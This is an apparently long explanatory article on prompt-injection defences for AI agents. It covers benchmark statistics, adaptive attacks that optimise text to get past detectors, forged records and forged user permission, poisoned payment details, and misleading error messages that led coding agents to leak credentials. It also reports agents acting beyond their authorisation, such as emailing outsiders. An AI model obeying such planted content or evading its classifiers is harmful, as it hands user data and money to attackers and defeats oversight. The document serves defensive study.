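The 720 failed attacks were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If all 720 had been independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%, the upper end of a 95% interval. With the scenario as the unit, the upper limit is about 4%. For example, if 3% of all possible scenarios worked every time and the rest never worked, a random set of 72 would contain no working ones about 11% of the time, and every attack would fail however often the testers repeated it.

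The repetitions help find unreliable attacks. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, compared with 10% in a single run. The test therefore gives good evidence that few attacks of this kind work even occasionally.

Both limits are also valid only if the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try. Trajectory Labs optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against auto mode or the tested models. It also connected every agent to a browser through its own software, so the results do not cover the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension.

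The test can't show how much auto mode contributed, because the Claude models were already very resistant without it. With the checks turned off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts. There was almost nothing left for auto mode to prevent. The clearest sign that reviewing actions helps comes from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Its Auto-review mode reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. (OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review after the test.)

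#### A reported failure and a dispute over its name

Willison responded to the announcement by asking for more independent confirmation. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker's code ran in 60–80% of attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode. The trials covered three variants, with five runs each.

Rehberger reported this to Anthropic. The company replied that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger paraphrased the rest of the reply as saying that auto mode is a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and does not promise security. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", which is a more modest claim than the August announcement might suggest. The news site The Register asked Anthropic for comment and received no response.

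The Next Web treats the attack as another case of a model following what it reads. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) at first discussed it as a test of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Three days later, Willison added a correction after a commenter pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead it to do something harmful while it pursues the user's task.

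If that description is right, Rehberger's result does not contradict Trajectory Labs', because they tested different things. The difference matters less to the victim, because the attacker's code has run on their computer in either case.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command. This may be partly because the classifier receives the command to terminate the process but not the tool outputs, which would normally contain the evidence that the process was malicious.

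### The extension to other apps and later changes

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that, starting the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the same choice between manual approval, automatic approval and no checks. Automatic approval is the default when the browser's side panel runs Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The guide advises users to keep watch, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The August test figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works on a browser agent's clicks and form entries.

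The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, as of November 12, interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in manual mode when a script runs Claude Code without a user present, or when an organisation uses the configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data.

The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the agent's own model requests. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses to run it. This is safer than Cursor's hooks, which by default let an action proceed when the check fails. But the server's built-in rules can differ from the ones a customer can print out, and a refusal may give only a broad category such as "Unauthorized Access". A company may therefore find it harder to work out why the classifier blocked an action.

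In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run after refusing three actions in a row or twenty in total, because there was no user to ask. Now it refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so a hijacked agent can keep proposing others.

Another gap is Code Mode, in which Claude writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs, but not the individual calls. A company can still forbid particular calls with fixed rules, but Anthropic warns that the agent can write shell commands in forms those rules don't match.

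## Attackers who adapt and try again

AgentDojo's built-in attacks don't change when a defence stops them. A real attacker can find out which defences are in place and reword the planted text until a version gets through. Defences that stop nearly every attack on a fixed list have often failed against people and programs that adapt this way.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

Suppose a detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks in a test set. Its detection rate is 99% against an attacker who picks one of the 100 at random. But an attacker who discovers the one it misses can send that one every time, so its detection rate against them is zero.

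More formally, let s(a) be the probability that attack text a succeeds against a defence. A test on a fixed set A estimates the average success rate,

(1/|A|) Σ s(a), summed over the texts a in A

An attacker with time to search looks for the text with the highest s(a) among all the texts they could write, and most of those texts aren't in any benchmark. The maximum s(a) can be close to 1 even when the average is close to 0.

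Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where many published defences against doctored images were defeated by variants of simple, known attacks. For images, an algorithm that needed little computation could usually find the attack. Text is harder to search, and one well-known method sends 256,000 queries to the target model to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Researchers who test defences for language models therefore tend to reuse a published list of attacks or run a generic search with little computation, and neither approach takes account of how the defence works.

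### Two studies from 2025

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences. Three were detectors: a small classifier from ProtectAI, a language model that answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a tool output contained an attack, and a filter for improbable-looking text. Four changed the agent's prompt or paraphrased the outside text, and one trained the model to resist attacks. The tests used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and agents running on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

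The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the agent and its defence, including the models' weights. They used an optimisation program to add a string to each planted instruction and adjust it until the agent was likely to call the attacker's tool. When the defence was a trained or prompted detector, they also optimised the string to make the detector classify the text as harmless.

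The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. The Llama agent had looked safe because ordinary attacks succeeded only 9% of the time, even with no defence. ProtectAI's classifier had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but flagged only 1% of the adapted attacks against the Vicuna agent and 10% of those against the Llama agent. With Vicuna as the yes-or-no judge, detection fell from 34% to zero.

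These were small models even in 2025, and few attackers have a complete copy of the system they want to attack. That October, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested a wider range of defences and attackers. They examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. One was Meta SecAlign, which later had the best balance of security and usefulness on AgentDyn.

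All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, keeps the promising ones and uses them to produce the next batch. The researchers tried four versions of this:

- gradient calculations, which require access to the model's internals
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves with practice
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model suggests the variations
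- an online competition with more than 500 human participants

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, the majority of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Two of the simplest defences were spotlighting, which marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. The researchers measured success rates as low as 1% against these two with AgentDojo's built-in attacks, but above 95% against both with the evolutionary search. The human participants also produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

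Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited scoring errors. They warn against using their results to rank the defences, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks. They also chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each defence, and did not try to measure how much effort a successful attack takes.

Given these studies, a near-zero success rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure. This applies to most of the AgentDojo results for defences such as Task Shield and MELON. AttriGuard is a partial exception, since He and colleagues also tested it against revised injections.

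### What a real attacker would have

Developers reply that these attackers have advantages real ones lack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that static benchmarks can give "a false sense of security" and reports tests with adaptive attackers. But it calls the test conditions "deliberately permissive", because the attacker optimises against the exact test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. According to Anthropic, real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt risks detection.

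This argument is reasonable for an agent inside a company, which may have its own instructions, tools and data. It is weaker for a consumer product, because anyone can install the same browser agent and practise the attack on their own account, as Zenity did with its Comet invitation. The intended victim can't see the failed attempts.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many people. Anthropic notes that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker who emails 1,000 people gets 1,000 attempts, and each recipient sees at most one.

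Nasr and colleagues defend their large computing budgets on similar grounds. They argue that a defence does not offer real security if an attacker can defeat it by renting a cluster of ordinary GPUs for a day. Most attackers may not go to that trouble. The injections that Google and Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages were mostly crude, so a defence that stops only crude attacks may still prevent a lot of harm.

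### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1% per attempt, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

Results from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark can test this formula. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It began as a competition in which people tried to hijack leading models in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and operating a computer. Participants aimed to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data, stealing it or moving money. The version in the Opus 5 system card uses 1,130 competition attacks that worked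 well across different models.

Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.998^15 ≈ 3.0%, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding does not quite explain the whole gap, since even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would predict 2.2%.

The gap is much larger in results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and in Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, reported by VentureBeat.

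| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted success | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
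| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time because p varies between scenarios. Some scenarios are easy to attack, and others may be impossible. Once attacks on the easy ones have succeeded, further attempts are mostly against scenarios where nothing works.

Suppose that 27 of the 28 Gray Swan scenarios were impossible against Opus 5 and that 5.6% of attempts worked in the other one. The average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15, very close to the reported figures. After 100 attempts it would be 3.6%, while the formula predicts 18%. (This is only an illustration, and other mixtures would fit equally well.)

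In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, which had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect successful attacks in about nine of the scenarios. But all of the successes, about 15 of them, were in the same scenario.

A low average can therefore hide one task that an attacker can hijack fairly reliably. The average greatly understates the risk for someone whose work resembles that task, while the formula overstates it for everyone else.

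The formula's estimate can also be too low, because it assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. In Chen and colleagues' browser tests, the original injections succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 4.0% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 28% chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts, but revised injections reached 79%.

#### Attacks that transfer between models

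The Gray Swan attempts come from a fixed collection, so nobody revised them after watching Opus 5 fail or resist. An attack "transfers" if it works on models other than the one its author was attacking. Selecting attacks that transfer removes weak attacks and flukes, which makes the test harder than one using a random sample. The test is also a sensible model of an attacker who can't practise on the target.

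But the selection leaves out attacks that exploit a peculiarity of one model. Those could be the most dangerous for that model, and an attacker focused on Opus 5 would look for them. The 2.0% is therefore not an upper limit on what such an attacker could achieve.

Anthropic says the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the others because it was one of the models that participants attacked in the competition. A model released after the competition has an advantage because participants could not test their attacks on it while writing them.

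### Reported rates through 2026

Attack success depends heavily on the product surface, meaning the way the agent acts on the world. In February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. (These percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later test.)

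The Opus 5 card, dated July 24, compares several later models. It gives figures for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. The figures below are for models that reasoned before acting. The coding and computer-use tests used probes on tool outputs as safeguards, and the browser test used the full auto mode.

| Surface | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
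|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
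| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, with 10 attempts per scenario.

Opus 5 is clearly more resistant than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces. The size of the gain in coding is uncertain because Gray Swan optimised that attacker against earlier models before reusing it on the newest ones. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, this could exaggerate the gain. A stronger attacker may also explain why Opus 4.8 did so much worse in coding than Opus 4.6 had in February.

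Mythos 5 shows that a low attack success rate on one surface doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded against it in coding and computer use, and it had the best Gray Swan result of any model until Opus 5. Yet almost a third of the browser attacks succeeded when it had no safeguards.

#### What the safeguards contributed

Probes reduced the number of coding scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4 for Opus 5 and from 23 to 15 for Opus 4.8. Their effect in computer use was smaller and less consistent. When Opus 5 acted without reasoning first, slightly more attempts succeeded with the probes (0.43%) than without them (0.39%), a difference of one attack in 2,800.

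Auto mode made a much larger difference in the browser. It cut the success rate of attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to one in 1,290, and against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. These models were vulnerable without safeguards, unlike in Trajectory Labs' 720-attempt test, so the safeguards must have stopped most of the attacks.

The browser test used only 129 scenarios, so zero successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but also describes it as a set of curated environments that contain high-quality attacks. It does not say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after auto mode blocked them. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that the ability to revise would matter a great deal.

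### Why companies' figures are hard to compare

In the Opus 5 card, attackers succeed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports a rate of 2.8% for Fable 5. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had a rate of 2.6%, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little.

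OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra after 15 attempts, also on Gray Swan attacks. This can't be compared directly with Opus 5's rate, which is about a quarter as high, because the two companies used different versions of the benchmark. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set, compared with 20.0% in Anthropic's card.

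The two companies also used different safeguards in their tests. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, and other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. That should put Claude at a disadvantage in Anthropic's comparison, which makes Claude's lead more credible. But readers can't tell from the two cards how Astra would have done on the same attacks without its safeguards, or Opus 5 with additional safeguards.

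Companies can also summarise the same run in very different ways. In the coding test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and in 33% of scenarios. The share of attempts is more relevant to someone who might encounter one stray attack, and the share of scenarios is more relevant to a persistent attacker's target.

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the gain may be smaller against an unfamiliar attacker. Astra also improved greatly on Gray Swan's attacks, which suggests that at least part of the gain carries over to other attackers.

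Scores for direct injection cannot replace either kind of test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks through the chat, but a higher one against attacks through tools and outside content.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a different measure. Google's researchers optimise each injection to be as strong as possible, then test it on many conversation histories that the attacker has not seen and record how often it extracts the user's private information. SecurityWeek reports that in one of Google's email tests, an attack that kept refining its text against the target succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. These results look worse than Gray Swan's figures partly because the models are old and partly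 because the attacker could practise on the target.

A fairer comparison would run the same attacker against every model and change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive, "isolated-variable" method of this kind, drawn from a study of 14 models. Even a good comparison goes out of date quickly. None of the system-card figures above covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

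### Falling rates and an unsolved problem

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Seven months later, The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 might have solved it for browsers, but noted in the article that the result of zero successful attacks applies only with auto mode on.

The gains are real, but they don't refute OpenAI's statement. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection whatever the attacker types, whereas the Opus 5 results show only that particular attackers failed within a particular number of attempts. In an earlier Anthropic test, an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time, a rate that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* still described as a meaningful risk.

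Whether 0.2% is low enough depends on how many agents an attack reaches and what those agents can do. If the Gray Swan rate held in ordinary use, an attacker who got a text of that quality in front of 10,000 agents could expect about 20 successes, whether or not the attempts were independent. Twenty bad summaries might be tolerable from agents that can only summarise public web pages, but if an agent can make payments or read a whole mailbox, its owner also needs to limit the damage each success can do.

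## Attacks that contain no recognisable instruction

Suppose an email in a user's inbox reads "Please forward the invoice to accounts." The right response depends on who sent it and what the user asked the agent to do.

| Sender | User's request | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | Summarise today's email | Mention the request in the summary but not act on it |
| A colleague | Do whatever this colleague asks today | Forward the invoice, because that is the task |
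| A fraudster with a fake invoice | Summarise today's email | Not forward it, because that would complete the attack |
| A fraudster with a fake invoice | Send any invoices to accounts | Not forward it, although the user asked for exactly this action |

A text classifier gives the sentence the same score in all four cases, so it must either flag the colleague's request or miss the fraudster's. A detector that also receives the user's request can flag the forwarding in the first and third cases, but it can't tell the second from the fourth without information on whether the invoice is genuine.

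Real attacks usually contain other clues that text classifiers rely on, such as odd phrasing. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) removed most of these clues by generating 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in only one clause. In one email the clause falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other it only invited an automated reply. Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 distinguished the two versions with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

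These classifiers were trained to detect a different kind of attack, so one trained on such pairs might do much better. But it would presumably also flag emails from people who really had permission. Li and colleagues found that the ProtectAI and PIGuard classifiers cut task completion to almost zero on AgentDyn, where every task includes a helpful instruction from a third party.

Agents also misjudge what the user wants when nobody is attacking them. In 100 scenarios, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an agent a colleague's email with two requests. The user had authorised only the first, and the second was to write to someone outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

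### False data

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. If a user tells an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, a fake invoice only has to contain the attacker's account number. The agent then follows the user's instructions and pays the attacker. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) calls this parameter poisoning. The agent makes the same tool call it would have made anyway, but with a recipient, amount or location chosen by the attacker.

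OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares screening for such well-developed attacks to "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. For example, a message with a false account number looks just like one with the correct number.

#### Forged records

Attackers can also forge the information an agent uses to decide what to trust. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide the data an agent reads into trusted data D_T, which the tool itself generates, and untrusted data D_U, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender field belongs to D_T and the body to D_U. The attacker adds some text, D_A, to the body. In an ordinary injection, the model treats D_A as part of its instructions, I. In a data injection, it treats D_A as part of the trusted data:

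LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))

An attack can work without a recognisable instruction because a model relies on how the text looks to infer where one record ends and the next begins. Ordinary software would treat a forged email inside another email's body as part of that body, but the model may take it for a separate message from someone the user trusts.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on real products:

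- Browser agents summarising product reviews clicked a button of the attacker's choice, which could be one that buys something. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, told to apply a fix from a project's maintainer, ran a stranger's command instead.
- The same three coding agents accepted malicious code after reading a forged record of the code they were supposed to review.

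Asking for the user's approval did not reliably help. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not say which button it would click. The coding agents explained their actions using the forged information, so the explanations looked reasonable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

Choi and colleagues then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and tested several defences with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

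| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Judges whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Adds unpredictable codes to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
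| Progent | Applies rules to tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in every row, and 0.2% of the time with no added defence. GPT-5.2's training had apparently made it resistant to ordinary injections but not to false data.

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck flagged 14, but identified the false data as the reason in only one case, so a person reviewing the other 13 alerts would have been looking for the wrong problem.

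Random labels work because an attacker can't predict a genuine field's code. ChatGPT Atlas labels the buttons on a page in a similar way, and the button attack failed against it. Labels did not help when the agent had to process a whole list, for example to add up transactions, because it often included the forged entry even though that entry had the wrong code.

The results come from one model, and the attacks assume that the attacker knows the format of the agent's data. That is a reasonable assumption for open-source tools and for products attackers can run themselves.

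#### Forged permission

An attacker can also forge a record of what the user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails intended to make an assistant send a reply when the user had asked only for information. After each failure, a judge model gave the email-writing model feedback. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common successful approach was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as permission.

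The assistant could send messages but could not check the forged message against the user's real sent mail. That check would have caught many of these forgeries, though not a false claim about a phone call.

### Bad advice from a genuine source

Coding agents constantly read error messages and act on them. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker controls a service that the agent is testing against, such as another team's backend. The service can legitimately report its own faults but has no authority over files or passwords on the developer's machine. Its error messages can still present an action on that machine as the fix for a fault.

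Unlike a wrong account number, these messages do contain requests, but they are hard to recognise because they resemble ordinary debugging advice. The researchers tested ten attacks, including stealing credentials, installing an unapproved package and trapping the agent in a loop of expensive retries. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%) across five models and versions of the same small application in four programming languages. Some of the goals were fairly mild, such as revealing an IP address, and one application is a narrow test of software development.

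They also placed identical text in three locations, making sure that the agent read it each time:

| Where the agent found the text | Success against GPT-5.4-mini | Success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A classifier that receives only this text must give it the same score every time, even though one location is over ten times as dangerous as another.

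Commercial coding products were more resistant. The attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three attacks that had rarely or never worked on these products succeeded in 33–73% of trials after the researchers reworded them. The products had therefore been responding at least partly to the wording rather than the action itself.

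Even when the agent was given a general warning about misleading diagnostics, attacks succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy against specific kinds of action reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then carried out only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests.

### Which detectors still have something to find

Fu and colleagues tested only changes to the prompt, so we can only infer how well other detectors would do. Many of their attacks end in an action that is suspicious in itself. An agent asked to repair a test has little reason to send a private key to another server, so a judge that compares actions with the user's request could flag this. A monitor in the operating system could also record the file access and the connection that followed. Installing a package is harder to judge, because repairs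 often require it.

When an attack relies on false data, the agent's action usually does serve the user's request, so the judge has little evidence that anything is wrong. The causal tests of actions probably have the same problem. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so a wrong account number would appear in both of its runs. MELON looks for actions that the agent would take without the user's request, and an invoice without instructions might not produce any. The performance of probes is harder to predict because most of their training examples contained planted instructions.

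The best remaining evidence is outside the text. For example, accounting software can compare an invoice's account number with the one it used for that supplier last month. This could catch a substituted number without judging the invoice's wording, but it would also flag a supplier that had genuinely changed banks, and it can't help with a first payment.

Structure also provides some evidence, and Choi and colleagues suggest that a classifier could learn to recognise forged records. Removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted fields is a poor substitute, because ordinary web addresses and file paths need the same punctuation. In tests on six models without an agent, removing it reduced the success rate of attacks on one common data format from 31–43% to at most 3%, but also reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 81–85% to 68–72%.

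### What the impossibility results prove

Several theorems seem to show that filtering can't work. Their assumptions determine how much they say about a real detector.

#### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that there are language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and that harmless prompts vary a great deal. It also assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel.

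One such puzzle is to compute r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square t times in a row, starting from r.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using a key derived from the puzzle's solution, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. Because the filter lacks the time to solve the puzzle, it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and obey it.

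A second theorem covers filters on a model's output, even those that run longer than the model. It assumes a measure of harm that the filter can't compute.

The theorems prove that such models exist, but they don't show that any current product is one. For the proof, Ball and colleagues built a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed artificial have later led to real thefts. That is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it gives no estimate of how many ordinary injections a classifier will miss. The results also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't cover probes.

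#### Wrappers and perfect guards

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, considered software that rewrites every input before the model reads it. They proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, it can't do all of the following:

- give similar inputs similar rewrites
- leave safe inputs unchanged
- make every result safe

The proof depends on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. If the software leaves every safe input unchanged and its output never jumps suddenly as the input changes, it must also leave some inputs on the boundary unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that blocks everything above a threshold, because its output jumps at that threshold. The theorem also doesn't cover output filters or human review.

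Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, showed that when a model can produce any string, a policy has a perfect output filter only if an algorithm can decide every case. For some policies, such as one that forbids programs according to what they will do when run, no such algorithm exists. Any filter for such a policy makes infinitely many errors, but those errors could all be on strings that hardly ever occur, so, as Amer and colleagues stress, the result sets no minimum average error rate. They also showed that a monitor able to stop each action can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions.

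#### Two situations that look the same

The result closest to the invoice problem comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who consider two situations in which an agent has exactly the same information, but an action is right in one and wrong in the other. Suppose the agent pays an invoice with probability p. It makes a mistake with probability p if the invoice is fake, and with probability 1 − p if it is genuine. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, however intelligent the agent is.

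If one in 1,000 such invoices is fake, an agent that always pays makes one mistake in 1,000, though it could be an expensive one. So the theorem doesn't mean that half of all payments go wrong, and it doesn't show that identical pairs exist in every deployment. Checking the account number with the supplier would give the agent new information to tell the two cases apart.

### Whether knowing the source is enough

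Knowing where each piece of data came from would often help an agent against these attacks. Li and colleagues point out that an instruction in a website's own interface is generally more reliable than the same instruction in a customer review.

But a record of the source is useful only if an attacker can't forge it. The coding agents that ran a stranger's command had been told to trust only the maintainer, but they misread who had written the comment. Software can prevent this by tracking where data came from separately from the text the model reads. CaMeL's strict mode did this and stopped every data injection, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. In normal mode, a bug lost some of the origin labels.

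Correctly labelling where data came from doesn't establish what that source should be allowed to determine. In the CARI attacks, for example, the error messages really did come from the service. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* proposes checking both where a value came from and whether that source may determine it for the current task. In its example, a review supports a particular location, but the system blocks the call because a review isn't an authorised source for that value.

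Someone still has to define that authority, and users are often vague. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 300 scenarios in which a user allowed another person to make a certain kind of request but didn't say what was off limits. Three models carried out 30–36% of the requests that exceeded this permission. When the conversation included earlier examples of proper requests, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

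Information can also be wrong even when it comes from a genuine, authorised source. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a customer new bank details, the email comes from the right address, and the supplier is normally authorised to provide those details. The customer would have to confirm the change another way, such as by calling a number already on file.

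## Limiting the damage without detecting the attack

A company that phones its supplier before paying into a new account is safe even if a fraudulent email has fooled its agent. Other defences extend this idea. Their designers assume planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. If an agent reads strangers' emails and private files but can't send anything out, an attacker can't use it to steal those files.

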